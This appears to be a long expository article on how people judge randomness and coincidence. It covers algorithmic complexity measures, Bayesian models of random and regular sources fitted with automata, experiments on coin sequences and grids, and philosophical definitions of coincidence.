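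HTHTHTHTHTHT has an estimated complexity of 27.0 bits, and HTTHTHHHTTTH has 36.1. The nine-bit difference means that the machines print the alternating string more than 500 times as often. Both estimates are far greater than 12, the number of tosses, so they are useful only for comparing strings. Unlike the difficulty predictor, the measure gives lower values on average to strings with symmetry or repeated blocks. It is also much finer than the simplest form of entropy, which depends only on the number of heads. This entropy puts HTHTHTHTHTHT in the most random class and divides strings of 12 tosses into only seven classes, while the complexity measure has 371 levels.

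Counting the outputs of trillions of machines avoids choosing one programming language, but it still requires choosing a kind of machine. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* acknowledges that the theory does not guarantee the correct ranking of short strings by complexity. It reports that machines with four, five, six and nine symbols give almost identical results for strings of heads and tails, with correlations above 0.99, and that the two-symbol machines agree with them closely. This agreement is reassuring, though all these machines have the same basic design.

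### What people produce

Gauvrit and colleagues applied the measure to 68 French schoolchildren aged 7 to 11. Each child imagined tossing a token with a green side and a red side eight times, and said each result aloud. The children's strings had an average complexity of 21.74, compared with 21.46 for all possible strings of eight. The difference is small on a scale that runs from 18.53 to 22.68, but it is statistically significant. The children avoided very simple strings and produced many mildly complex ones, but they produced no more of the most complex strings than chance would. Age made no significant difference. The 34 adults who wrote ten letters for *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* did not reach the highest complexity either.

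Gauvrit and colleagues suggest that people may alternate too much because they aim for complexity and only partly succeed. In their data, strings of medium or slightly higher complexity tend to alternate more than half the time, while the simplest and the most complex strings tend to repeat. The children's results are consistent with this conjecture but don't test it, because a child who only avoided long runs would produce the same kind of strings.

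The largest application so far is an online study by Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues (2017), *Human behavioral complexity peaks at age 25*, which collected responses from 3,429 people aged 4 to 91. Participants made up 12 coin tosses and ten rolls of a die, guessed ten cards, pointed ten times at one of nine circles, and blackened cells in a three-by-three grid. Average complexity rose until about age 25, declined slowly until 60 and then fell faster. The study compared people of different ages at one time, so some of the differences may come from generation or from who chose to take part.

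The researchers treat these tasks mainly as tests of attention and of the ability to suppress habitual responses, which are separate from beliefs about chance. In the grid task, by contrast, participants could keep changing the grid until it looked right, and their scores had almost no correlation with scores on the other tasks. It was also the only task on which people who attributed some of their coincidences to extrasensory perception or similar forces produced less complex results, and this effect was tiny.

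More recent work extends the measure to longer sequences and other species. The machine counts cover only short strings, so *The role of the working memory storage component in a random-like series* divides series of more than 100 items into chunks of 11 and averages the results. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023), in *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, apply the measure to the behaviour of people and of animals, including ants.

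*Algorithmic complexity for psychology* uses the measure to analyse ratings that William Matthews collected for a 2013 study, in which people judged the randomness of sequences of 21 symbols. The researchers moved a window along each sequence, one symbol at a time, and averaged the complexity of the strings that appeared in it. The average accounted for 54% of the variation in the ratings with a window of four symbols, 50% with five, and almost none with ten. People therefore seem to judge a long sequence by short stretches of it, about as long as the number of items they can hold in mind at once.

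## Randomness as an inference about the source

Algorithmic complexity is a property of a sequence, whatever produced it. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum started instead from the process that produces the sequence. Kahneman and Tversky had proposed that people judge a sequence by how well it represents a random process, but they had no general definition of representativeness. In *Randomness and Coincidences* (2001), Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggested that a sequence represents a random process to the extent that it is evidence that such a process produced it.

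The logarithmic form of Bayes' rule already contains a measure of evidence, the log likelihood ratio. Griffiths and Tenenbaum used it to define how random a sequence x seems:

randomness(x) = log P(x | random) − log P(x | regular)

This randomness score is positive when a random process is more likely than a regular one to produce x, and negative when a regular process is more likely to. It excludes the prior odds, so someone can see a sequence with a very low score and still believe the coin is fair, because trick coins are rare.

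A fair coin produces every sequence of the same length with the same probability, so the first term is the same for HHHHHHHH and HTHTTHTT. The difference in how random they seem must come from the second term, so the theory depends on which regular processes people have in mind.

Griffiths and colleagues, who gave the fullest version of the account in 2018, offer a counterexample to the simpler theory that people compare kinds of result, such as "all heads" and "a mixture", and call the less probable kind less random. The sequence HHHHTHTTHHHTHTHHTHTTHHH has 15 heads in 23 tosses. A fair coin gives exactly 15 heads in 23 tosses 5.8% of the time, and four heads in four tosses 6.25% of the time. The long sequence therefore belongs to the less probable kind, but it presumably looks more random than HHHH.

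### A coin of unknown bias

In the 2001 model, the regular process is a coin with an unknown bias, and every bias is equally plausible. Averaging over all the biases gives a simple result for a sequence of n tosses with h heads:

P(x | regular) = 1 / [(n + 1) × number of sequences of n tosses with h heads]

The table applies it to eight tosses, with the score in base-2 logarithms.

| Heads | Sequences with that many heads | P(x given regular) | Likelihood ratio, random to regular | Score |
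|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 1 | 1/9 | 0.04 | −4.8 |
| 1 or 7 | 8 | 1/72 | 0.28 | −1.8 |
| 2 or 6 | 28 | 1/252 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 3 or 5 | 56 | 1/504 | 1.97 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 70 | 1/630 | 2.46 | +1.3 |

HHHHHHHH favours the coin of unknown bias by about 28 to 1, while HTHTTHTT, with three heads, favours the fair coin by about 2 to 1. If people are judging the source, the model therefore reproduces the usual answer to the puzzle about eight tosses. But its score depends only on the number of heads, so HHHHTTTT gets the same one as HTTHTHHT.

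### Guesses sent to a radio station

Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested the model on data from programmes broadcast by the Zenith Radio Corporation in 1937, in which a group of psychics tried to transmit a random sequence of five binary symbols, such as heads and tails or black and white. Listeners wrote down what they thought they had received, one symbol at a time, and posted it to the station. The 20,099 responses bore no systematic relation to the sequences transmitted, but the listeners strongly preferred some sequences to others.

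The model assumes that listeners chose each symbol by comparing how random the sequence would look with H and with T. They did this for the whole sequence so far and for every shorter stretch at the end of it, which is a numerical version of local representativeness. Under the coin model, a stretch with h heads and t tails multiplies the odds of choosing H next by

[(t + 1) / (h + 1)]^λ

where λ sets how strongly the comparison affects the choice.

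Suppose a listener has written HHT. The last symbol, T, contributes a factor of 2 in favour of H. The last two, HT, contribute a factor of 1, and all three contribute 2/3. The product is 4/3, so with the best-fitting λ of 0.6 the model predicts that the listener will write H next about 54% of the time. Writing T would balance the whole sequence, but avoiding a repeat of the last symbol has slightly more weight. After a single H, the model predicts T 60% of the time, in line with the alternation rates that people produce in experiments.

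Treating HHTHT and TTHTH as the same pattern leaves 16 patterns. For 15 of them, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the listeners' choices, and a rank correlation of 0.97. Griffiths and Tenenbaum left out the sixteenth, HTHTH. The model predicts that it is the most common pattern, at about 16% of responses by the formula above, but listeners wrote it far less often. The explanation is that perfect alternation is a regularity, and a model that only counts heads cannot account for it. This is plausible, but both correlations exclude the pattern that the model predicted worst.

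The listeners were also trying to receive a message rather than to be random, and the model assumes that what came to mind was whatever looked most random. Castillo and colleagues have since argued that the mind generates sequences by a general process of local sampling. If so, guesses could show systematic patterns without people judging randomness at all.

The same definition applies to single numbers, for which local representativeness is hard to interpret. When 1,770 people picked a number from 0 to 9, in studies that Kubovy and Psotka combined in 1976, they chose 7 most often. Griffiths and Tenenbaum listed some regularities (multiples of 2, 3 and 5, powers of 2, and the endpoints 0, 1 and 9), added chance as one more possibility, and weighted them all equally. The number 7 fits none of the regularities, so it favours a random process by 8 to 1, while 0 favours a regular one by 2.25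 to 1. These ratios had a rank correlation of 0.99 with people's choices. However, the researchers chose the list, which includes the even numbers but not the odd numbers or the primes. Adding either would make 7 look less random.

### From the score to algorithmic complexity

Instead of listing regularities one by one, a theorist could count anything that a computer program can produce. A random program prints x with a probability of about 2^−K(x), where K(x) is the algorithmic complexity of x, so this can serve as P(x | regular). A fair coin produces x with probability 2^−length(x). Putting both into the definition, with base-2 logarithms, gives

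randomness(x) = log₂ 2^−length(x) − log₂ 2^−K(x) = K(x) − length(x)

For a million heads, K(x) is tiny and the score is close to minus one million. For a sequence with no pattern, K(x) is about equal to the sequence's length and the score is near zero. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one whose K(x) is about equal to its length, and here that definition follows from an inference about the source.

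A weighted average of all the probability distributions that a program can calculate also equals 2^−K(x), up to a constant factor.

The derivation assumes that regular processes favour short programs so strongly that each extra bit halves the probability of the result. It also ignores the constant factor, which matters for sequences as short as eight tosses. Finally, it assumes a judge who can detect any pattern a program can produce. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out in *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness* that a computer's random number generator can be a very short program whose output people could hardly distinguish from coin tosses.

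The derivation also shows how to repair the theory. Any choice of P(x | regular) defines a measure of complexity, −log₂ P(x | regular), so researchers can replace the all-purpose computer with a weaker machine that produces only the patterns people notice. In this account, a complex sequence seems random because a simple process would rarely produce it, whereas Falk and Konold argue that it seems random because people fail to encode it.

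### A machine that repeats short patterns

In 2003 Griffiths and Tenenbaum described a weaker machine of this kind, a hidden Markov model. Such a model moves between hidden states, each of which produces a visible symbol. Theirs has four repeating patterns: H, T, HT and TH. The first two need one state each, and the alternating patterns need two each to keep track of which symbol comes next, so there are six states in all.

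Two parameters control the machine:

- δ is the probability of continuing the current pattern at each toss.
- α controls which pattern the machine starts when it stops continuing. The probability of starting a pattern is proportional to α if it has one symbol and to α² if it has two. Since α is less than 1, the machine starts alternating patterns less often.

Starting a run therefore has probability Cα, and starting an alternating stretch has probability Cα², where C = (1 − δ) / (2α + 2α²).

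HHTTHTHTH consists of the runs HH and TT and the alternating stretch HTHTH. The machine starts three patterns and continues them six times, so the probability is

Cα × Cα × Cα² × δ⁶ = C³α⁴δ⁶

The exponent of α is 4, the sequence's score on Falk and Konold's difficulty predictor, which assigns one point to each run and two to each alternating stretch. If the machine could produce a sequence in several ways, the model uses the most probable one, just as the difficulty predictor uses the lowest total.

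If δ = 0.5 and α = (√3 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.366, then C = 0.5 and the machine produces HHTTHTHTH with probability 0.5⁹ × α⁴. A fair coin produces it with probability 0.5⁹, so the likelihood ratio in favour of chance is 1/α⁴. In general, each point on the difficulty predictor multiplies the odds in favour of chance by about 2.7. Falk and Konold's formula therefore gives the randomness score of someone who thinks that regular processes work like this machine. The machine's probabilities add up to less than one over all sequences, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

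Griffiths and Tenenbaum then adjusted the two parameters to fit the ratings of 21-toss sequences from Falk and Konold's first experiment. With δ = 0.525 and α = 0.107, the correlation was 0.99. The correlation was 0.93 for a slightly simplified version of the difficulty predictor, which counts alternating stretches of odd length as single patterns.

The fitted values explain why people take frequent alternation as a sign of chance. The machine starts a new run with probability 0.21, while a fair coin changes symbol with probability 0.5, so each new run favours chance by about 2.3 to 1. Each repeated symbol favours the machine by only 1.05 to 1. The machine starts an alternating pattern with a probability of only 0.02, so three alternating tosses are more likely to be three separate runs, and alternation counts as a pattern only from about four tosses. A sequence that changes symbol slightly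 too often therefore gains evidence for chance without showing an obvious pattern.

The new values also account for sequence length, which the difficulty predictor ignores. HHTHT scores 3.33 in natural logarithms, while 17 heads followed by THT scores 2.61. But the rise from 0.93 to 0.99 is weak evidence for the theory, because the model had two adjustable parameters and the data are ten average ratings that rise to a single peak and then fall.

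### Memory for symmetry and copies

The six-state machine has no memory beyond its current state, so it cannot detect when the second half of a sequence mirrors the first. Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore turned to the linguist Noam Chomsky's hierarchy, which ranks computing machines by the patterns they can recognise. Machines higher in the hierarchy have more memory.

A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored symbol first, like a pile of plates. A machine that stores HHHT in a stack and reads it back gets THHH, so the whole sequence, HHHTTHHH, is symmetrical. A queue returns symbols in the order they arrived, so the machine gets HHHT again and the second half of the sequence copies the first.

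| Machine | Memory | Regularities |
|---|---|---|
| Finite state automaton | Current state only | Repeated short patterns |
| Pushdown automaton | Stack | Repeated patterns and symmetry |
| Queue automaton | Queue | Repeated patterns and copies |
| Stack automaton | Stack in which every item is readable | All of these |

Symmetry here means either a mirror image, as in HHHTTHHH, or a mirror image with heads and tails exchanged, as in TTTTHHHH. In the probabilistic version, the machine first chooses a method. It either repeats short patterns for the whole sequence, or produces half the sequence that way and completes it by reflecting or copying that half. The researchers estimate the probability of each method from people's answers.

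To predict those answers, they convert the score into a probability of saying "random":

log odds of "random" = λ × randomness(x) + ψ

Here ψ is the log prior odds, and λ is the weight that people give to the evidence. A value of 1 is what Bayes' rule requires. (This λ is separate from the one in the radio model.)

In Lopes and Oden's experiment, people classified sequences of eight symbols as random or nonrandom. This was a natural test because people had treated symmetry as a sign of a nonrandom source. Griffiths and Tenenbaum used the results from participants who had no information about the source. The finite state automaton reached a correlation of 0.90 with these results but could not reproduce the effect of symmetry. The pushdown automaton reached 0.98, with a probability of 0.49 for mirror images.

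HTTHHTTH and HTTHTTTH each have four changes, but only the first is symmetrical. With the fitted values, the regular process is about 300 times as likely to produce the first as the second. But the fitted λ is only 0.125, so this difference just doubles the odds of calling the first one nonrandom. When the researchers fixed λ at 1, the correlation fell only to 0.97. It is therefore hard to tell from these data whether people weigh the evidence correctly or give it an eighth of its proper weight.

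### Seeing the whole sequence or one toss at a time

To test the additions to their model on more detailed data, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 40 MIT undergraduates to classify sequences of eight tosses as coming from a fair coin or from some other, unspecified process. Each student judged 128 sequences, which cover all 256 possible sequences if swapping heads and tails makes no difference. Half the students saw each sequence all at once, and the others saw one toss at a time, each shown for 0.3 seconds with 0.3-second gaps in between.

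The researchers also extended the machine's repertoire from four patterns to 22, so that it included every basic pattern of up to four symbols, such as HHT or HTTT. The extended machine had 72 states but still only two parameters, δ and α. It fitted the data from both groups better.

For students who saw whole sequences, the stack automaton fitted best, with a correlation of 0.83. Mirror images, exchanged mirror images and copies each improved the fit. For students who saw one toss at a time, the queue automaton fitted best, with a correlation of about 0.75. Copies improved the fit, but adding symmetry did not improve it significantly. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that working memory operates more like a queue than a stack. People can compare the two ends of a sequence on a screen, but in memory they go through the tosses in the order they arrived.

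That conclusion is less secure than the group results suggest. In the 2004 analysis, the effect of adding symmetry to the queue automaton was not quite significant (p = 0.058). When Griffiths and colleagues fitted each student separately, the queue automaton was the best match for only ten of the 20 who saw one toss at a time, and a machine that detects symmetry was the best match for eight. Among the 20 who saw whole sequences, the stack automaton and the pushdown automaton were each the best match for seven.

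The model did well at predicting answers it had not been fitted to. Griffiths and Tenenbaum fitted it to four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, using each fifth as the test once. The average correlation was 0.79 for whole sequences and 0.73 for single tosses. They also split the 20 students who saw whole sequences into random halves, ten times. The two halves' answers had an average correlation of 0.73. The model, fitted to one half, had a correlation of 0.76 with the other, so it predicted the second half's answers slightly better than the first half's answers did. With the same parameter values, the model had a correlation of 0.94 with Falk and Konold's ratings and 0.91 with Lopes and Oden's data. These results are better evidence than the separate fits because they required no adjustments for the older experiments.

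The 2018 paper also compares the automata with the small-Turing-machine measure that Gauvrit and colleagues developed. For this measure, P(x | regular) is the share of outputs from five-state machines that match x. Its correlation was 0.38 for whole sequences, compared with 0.83 for the stack automaton, and 0.45 for single tosses, compared with 0.75 for the queue automaton. The Turing measure adds no parameters to λ and ψ, while the stack automaton has seven in all, but the automata still did better on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters.

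Symmetrical and copied sequences make up less than a fifth of the 256 sequences, but they accounted for 43% of the Turing measure's squared error when students saw whole sequences. The measure rated them as more random than people did, perhaps because very small machines seldom produce such patterns. Even the simplest automaton, which also cannot detect symmetry, fitted better.

### Filling in a hidden toss

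In these experiments, researchers inferred from judgments of randomness which regular processes people might have in mind. Griffiths and colleagues' second experiment measured P(x | regular) more directly. Students saw eight tosses with one covered by a box, read that the process was not random, and guessed whether the hidden toss was heads or tails.

The computer put each guess into the sequence and later showed the result again with a different toss covered. A student who thinks regular processes repeat themselves might turn HHTHHHHH into HHHHHHHH when the third toss is hidden. After enough steps, each sequence appears about as often as the student thinks a regular process would produce it. The method adapts Gibbs sampling, a standard technique for drawing samples from a complicated distribution by changing one variable at a time. Each student worked on 40 sequences for 16 steps each, making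 640 guesses. The researchers excluded the data from two of the 25 students, who had pressed the same key over and over.

TTTTTTTT made up 8.5% of the resulting distribution and HHHHHHHH 6.8%, while the rarest sequence, HHTTTTHT, made up 0.01%. If all sequences were equally common, each would make up 0.4%. The next table compares the automata with this distribution. "New data" is the average correlation with the fifth of the data left out of each fit.

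| Machine | 4 patterns: all data | 4 patterns: new data | 22 patterns: all data | 22 patterns: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite state | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Pushdown | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Queue | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Stack | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

The stack automaton again performed best, and symmetry clearly matters. It is less certain that copies matter, since they raised the correlation with new data only from 0.76 to 0.77. The larger repertoire improved the fit slightly but made predictions much worse, a sign of overfitting, though it had done better in the first experiment. The small-Turing-machine measure reached 0.65 on all the data.

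The distribution from this experiment also predicted the judgments of whole sequences in the first. The researchers kept the four-pattern stack automaton as fitted to the hidden tosses and adjusted only λ and ψ. The correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.83 when every parameter was free. The best λ was 1.02 and the best ψ was almost exactly 0, so the students' answers matched those of someone who starts with even odds and weighs the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. This is the strongest support for the account in the 2018 paper, because the regular process was fitted to data from different students doing a different task.

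The method assumes that people choose heads and tails in proportion to how likely they think each is. Someone who always chose the likelier symbol would end up with the most regular sequences too often. The method also gives little information about sequences that seem very random, because they rarely appear. The 23 students made 14,720 guesses, so a frequency of 0.01% represents one or two appearances at most.

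### Grids that are hard to remember but look regular

Zhao, Hahn and Osherson (2014), in *Perception and Identification of Random Events*, tested the idea that people judge randomness by how hard something is to encode. They used two-colour grids of 16 by 16 cells. Some were mirror grids, in which one half was random and the other half was its reflection across a diagonal. They filled the rest, which had no symmetry, cell by cell using a process with a fixed alternation rate between 0.1 and 0.9.

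Twenty Princeton students each studied a grid for as long as they liked, then judged whether a second grid was the same. The second grid was either identical or had ten cells changed. Changes were harder to detect in mirror grids than in the others, whatever the alternation rate. Another 20 students saw a mirror grid beside an ordinary one and chose the one that looked random. They chose the mirror grid significantly less than half the time, except when the other grid had an alternation rate of 0.85 or 0.9. Afterwards, every student gave symmetry as the reason for rejecting the mirror grids.

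If people judged randomness by how hard a grid is to encode, the mirror grids should have looked more random. Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by scale, since symmetry is a property of the whole grid and spotting a changed cell requires local detail. A defender of Falk and Konold could reply that detecting changes isn't the same as encoding. Copying was one of the tasks in the original experiments, and a student copying a mirror grid could save half the work. Zhao and colleagues argue that the encoding theory should also hold for everyday memory, which keeps only part of what people see.

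Griffiths and colleagues reply that their account depends on what can be inferred from a grid about its source, not on how hard the grid is to process, and that a symmetrical grid is evidence of a regular source. They also fitted a model to the students' choices. The model assumes that a regular grid comes from a process with an unknown alternation rate, most plausibly near 0 or 1. It reproduced the U-shaped curve in the data (rank correlation 0.97), in which students were most willing to choose the mirror grid when the other grid alternated very rarely or very often.

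The reply is right that the experiment does not refute the account, but the model explains only part of the result. The model's regular process has no symmetry, and the researchers fitted the randomness of the mirror grids as a constant. The curve comes entirely from the ordinary grids. A machine with a stack could in principle explain why the mirror grids look regular, but the 2018 paper tests such machines only on sequences.

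Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps show where the bias towards alternation arises. Students saw larger grids in which one half was random and the other had a fixed alternation rate. Some had to find the boundary between the halves, with no mention of randomness, while others had to say which half was random. When the rate was 0.56, the first group found the boundary more often than chance, but the second group picked the random half only 40% of the time. Feedback after each answer raised the second group's accuracy to the level of the first, but did not help people find the boundary.

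On the inference account, feedback could work by teaching people how the experiment's regular source behaves. Zhao and colleagues attribute the bias to people's concept of randomness, because their students found the boundary between a random half and a non-random half about equally well whether the non-random half alternated too much or too little. But *Detecting deviations from randomness* found that extra alternations were harder to see than extra repetitions, so perception may also contribute.

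### What the fitted values leave open

An account that can choose its regular processes freely could explain almost any judgment, so it matters how well the data determine them. The 20 students who saw whole sequences provide a direct check, because Griffiths and Tenenbaum, and later their colleagues, fitted the stack automaton to the same judgments three times. These are the probabilities they reported for each way of producing a regular sequence:

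| Method | 2003 | 2004 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating short patterns | 43% | 75% | 30% |
| Mirror image | 50% | 21% | 49% |
| Mirror image with H and T exchanged | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Copy | 7% | 4% | 20% |

The correlation with the students' answers was 0.83 each time. The 2018 version calculates the probabilities of changing pattern slightly differently, which may explain some of its differences from the earlier versions. The 2003 and 2004 versions appear to use the same model, and their significance tests give identical values, so very different weights must have fitted the data equally well. One reason is that λ, which was 0.53 in the first fit and 0.26 in the second, can compensate for the change in weights. It is therefore safe to say that symmetry affects people's judgments, but not that it accounts for half of what they regard as regular.

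Griffiths and colleagues checked whether their procedure could recover known parameter values by fitting the model to answers simulated from each automaton. The correlations between the estimated and true values ranged from 0.81 to above 0.95. But each simulated data set had 1,000 participants, while each real group had 20, so the check shows that the method works with far more data than the researchers had.

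The students in both experiments judged sequences of only eight tosses. Symmetry is easy to see at that length and may matter much less in a sequence of 50. The comparison between stacks and queues also uses two different groups of 20 people, so some of the difference could come from the people rather than from how they saw the sequences. The bomb-map ratings that Griffiths and colleagues collected from 118 undergraduates for the same paper extend the account to clusters of points but do not test the automata.

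Researchers still treat the question as open. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes four models of subjective randomness side by side: the inference account, difficulty of encoding, finite experience and local representativeness.

Measuring regular processes in the world, instead of estimating them from people's answers, gives the inference account less freedom to fit the data. In 2010, Hsu, Griffiths and Schreiber counted how often each black-and-white pattern on a four-by-four grid appeared in photographs of natural scenes, and found that people judged the rarer patterns to be more random. The account predicts this if people's idea of a regular process comes from what they see around them. However, the counts mainly captured how neighbouring cells are related, and Zhao and colleagues note that symmetry was a difficulty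 for this study too.

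## What makes an event a coincidence

On 11 September 2002, a year after the attacks on New York and Washington, the evening draw in the New York lottery's three-digit game came up 9-1-1. According to CBS News' *Thousands Had Winning 9-1-1 Numbers*, 5,631 people had picked the winning numbers, and a spokeswoman said that the lottery had followed its usual random procedure. Many people doubted that the result was due to chance, much as they would doubt a coin that landed heads eight times in a row. *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories* (Griffiths, 2004) reports that the lottery opened an internal investigation, and that one psychologist told a newspaper that New Yorkers might have caused the result by all thinking the same thing at the same time.

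Almost everyone would accept that the draw was a coincidence, but researchers have defined the word in at least six ways. Some definitions describe the event, so a person can be wrong about whether something was a coincidence. Others describe the experience of the person who notices the event.

### Improbable events and improbable kinds

The simplest definition of a coincidence, an improbable event, is too broad. Each digit in the lottery is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so 9-1-1 and 7-2-3 each had a probability of 1 in 1,000, but few people would have remarked on 7-2-3.

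The definition also ranks events badly. Griffiths imagines someone who meets four people at a party, all born on 3 August. If all dates are equally likely, the probability is 1 in 17.7 billion. The probability is the same for birthdays on 14 May, 8 July, 21 August and 4 October, in that order, so these four unremarkable birthdays are far less probable than the 9-1-1 draw. Johansen and Osman (2015) point out in *Coincidences* that pouring a jar of coins onto the floor produces an extremely improbable arrangement of heads and tails. The definition ignores the observer, but it makes almost any event a coincidence if someone describes it in enough detail.

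In 1991 the philosopher George Schlesinger proposed that a coincidence is an event of an improbable kind. The probability that four people all share a birthday is 1 in 48.6 million, while the probability that they all have different birthdays is about 98%. Ruma Falk had hinted at the same idea when she suggested that people who hear about a coincidence probably think of it as an example of a general kind, without all its details.

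This definition gives the right answer about the party, but every event belongs to many kinds. Griffiths lists several kinds for the four birthdays on 3 August, and these kinds have very different probabilities.

| Kind | Probability |
|---|---|
| All on 3 August | 1 in 17.7 billion |
| All on the same day | 1 in 48.6 million |
| All in August | 1 in 19,000 |
| All between 22 June and 26 November | 1 in 28 |
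| Any four birthdays | 1 |

"All on the same day" is obviously the best choice, but nothing in the definition explains why. The lottery has the same problem. Ross, a mathematician at the University of Hawaii, calculated that with two draws a day, the chance that the numbers will match the date at least once in a year is about 52%, or 45% without the dates that need four digits, such as 11 October (10/11). The 9-1-1 draw was therefore unremarkable as a match with the date, though it still had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in that draw on that anniversary. CBS News mentions a similar case in New Jersey, where the lottery drew 5-8-7 on the day that American Airlines Flight 587 crashed. A kind that included both draws would have to be something like "numbers that match the news", and it is hard to say how many numbers would qualify.

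An unremarkable result can also belong to a rare kind. Getting 15 heads and eight tails in 23 tosses, for example, is slightly less likely than getting four heads in four tosses. The problem is worse for longer sequences. In 1,000 tosses, no particular number of heads has a probability above about 2.5%, so by this measure every possible result would be a greater coincidence than four heads in four tosses.

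A defender of the definition could add together the probabilities of all results that are at least as lopsided. The probability of 15 or more of either outcome in 23 tosses is 21%, and the probability of four tosses all coming out alike is 12.5%, which puts the two sequences in the right order. However, this method works only if lopsidedness is the feature that matters. It matters for coins because a biased coin would produce it, so the method implicitly relies on a rival explanation of the tosses.

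### Surprise and meaning

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller gave a different definition in 1989, which Griffiths quotes: "a surprising concurrence of events, perceived as meaningfully related, with no apparent causal connection". This definition distinguishes 9-1-1 from 7-2-3, because only the first had an obvious meaning that day. But it does not specify who has to find the events surprising and meaningfully related.

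An American born on 23 July, or 7/23, might have been struck by a draw of 7-2-3. Christopher Rump, who taught probability at the University of Buffalo, told CBS News that whatever numbers came up next would surely have a special meaning for someone. If meaning something to one person is enough to make a draw a coincidence, almost every draw is a coincidence for somebody.

The 9-1-1 draw also meets a stricter requirement, that many people shared the meaning before the event. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Many Picked Lottery's 9-1-1*, so many people wanted the number that the lottery stopped selling it the day before the anniversary.

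Even when people see the same meaning in a coincidence, it can affect them differently. Johansen and Osman describe identical twins, separated at birth, who met 40 years later. Each had married a woman named Linda and then one named Betty, and they had been in the audience of *The Tonight Show* on the same night. These facts surprise most readers, but they probably surprised the twins far more.

The phrase "no apparent causal connection" in Diaconis and Mosteller's definition creates another difficulty. De Rizzo (2021), in *Explaining coincidences*, discusses a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading woman always fall ill at the same time, because they eat together and have shared tainted food. Under that definition, the illnesses were a coincidence until someone found out about the food. Most people would instead say that the illnesses were never a coincidence and only seemed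 to be one. The definition describes how an event looks to someone, whereas people often use "coincidence" to describe what really happened.

### Independent causes

Philosophers have mostly tried to define coincidences by how events actually came about. In *Causes and Coincidences*, Owens (1992) defines a coincidence as an event that can be divided into parts with independent causal histories. One of his examples is finding himself on the same cruise as an old enemy. The meeting is a coincidence if the two men booked for unrelated reasons, but not if the enemy booked because he knew Owens would be there, however surprised Owens might be. Likewise, the shared food rules out a coincidence in the theatre company, whether or not anyone knows about it.

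Any two events share some cause if one goes back far enough, perhaps to the Big Bang, so those who define a coincidence as events with no common cause count only important causes. Lando (2017) argues in *Coincidence and Common Cause* that this view is still wrong, because the parts of a coincidence can share an important cause. In her main example, as Bhogal recounts in *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation*, a boy throws a ball too high, and it bounces off one balcony and then another, striking the high A on a grand piano on each. One throw caused both notes, but it seems a coincidence that the notes were the same.

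De Rizzo doubts this example, because hitting the first key helped to send the ball to the second. He replaces the ball with a toy plane that breaks in two in the air, and each half hits an A on a different piano. He also describes 100 urns, each containing balls numbered 1 to 100. A machine draws a ball from the first urn, and the ball's number determines which urn the machine draws from next. If it draws a 4 from the first urn and then another 4 from the fourth, the match is a coincidence, even though one press of a switch started the process. These examples support Lando's point more convincingly than the ball does.

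Bhogal concludes that whether a match is a coincidence depends on how well one can explain it. The ball's path is a good explanation of why it hit two high As, but a poor explanation of why the two notes were the same, because a different path could have produced two low Gs or any other matching pair. In a coincidence, the only available explanation of the match is too specific in this way.

In the eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. If either sex were equally likely to be ahead in any year, the probability of this would be about 1 in 5 × 10²⁴. The details of every conception would explain the exact figures, but the pattern has a more general explanation. Evolution tends to produce equal numbers of males and females at sexual maturity, and more boys die before then, so more boys are born. The pattern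 is not a coincidence, because this explanation would still account for it if the yearly totals had been different.

Bhogal's account also allows coincidences to come in degrees. Meeting the same stranger on the flights to and from Denver is less of a coincidence if both flights had features that would attract both travellers. The account also covers events that have separate causes but follow the same law. Momentum is conserved in every collision physicists have observed, and this is no coincidence even though the collisions did not cause one another.

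De Rizzo objects that a general explanation is not always enough to rule out coincidence. Two photons in a vacuum travel at the same speed. One could explain this by giving the speed of each photon, or by citing the law that all photons in a vacuum travel at the speed of light. He sets up the case so that both explanations apply in equally many possible situations, but only the law shows that the match is no coincidence. He therefore proposes that events are not a coincidence when a single lawlike pattern covers them together. For example, ignoring air resistance, a bullet fired horizontally and a cartridge case dropped from the same height at the same moment reach the ground together because gravity accelerates both equally.

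This account also covers mathematics, where facts have no causes and could not have been otherwise. Typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal of a calculator's keypad forwards and then backwards gives numbers such as 123321 and 258852. All 16 of these numbers are divisible by 37. One short proof covers them all, because the three digits always go up or down in equal steps, and any number built this way is a multiple of 1,221, which is 33 × 37. The thirteenth digit of both π and e, counting the digit before the decimal point, is 9, but no such shared reason explains this match. The first two definitions cannot distinguish these cases, because both facts are certain.

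De Rizzo treats coincidence as a fact about the world, so he does not require surprise, or even a match between the events. He counts it as a coincidence that he washed his hands while the Queen of England was walking her dogs. On this view almost any two unconnected events form a coincidence, which leaves unexplained why people notice so few of them. Bhogal requires a striking match but does not analyse what makes it striking, and mentions Lando's suggestion that the answer is probably psychological. Melas and Salis (2022) argue that independent causes are not enough to make something a coincidence, and that it also depends on what an observer knows.

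### A rival explanation

Pierre-Simon Laplace's *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, which Griffiths quotes, helps to explain why some matches are striking. Laplace imagined letters on a table that spell CONSTANTINOPLE. The 14 letters have about 3.6 billion different arrangements, and a random shuffle is as likely to produce this one as any other. People would still suspect that the order was deliberate, because someone trying to spell a word is far more likely than a random shuffle to produce it. Laplace added that nobody would be suspicious if the word did not exist in any language.

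According to Griffiths, the philosopher Paul Horwich gave a similar account of coincidences in 1982. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in a review of Horwich's book that a result is surprising when it would be much more probable under another hypothesis that is "not entirely untenable".

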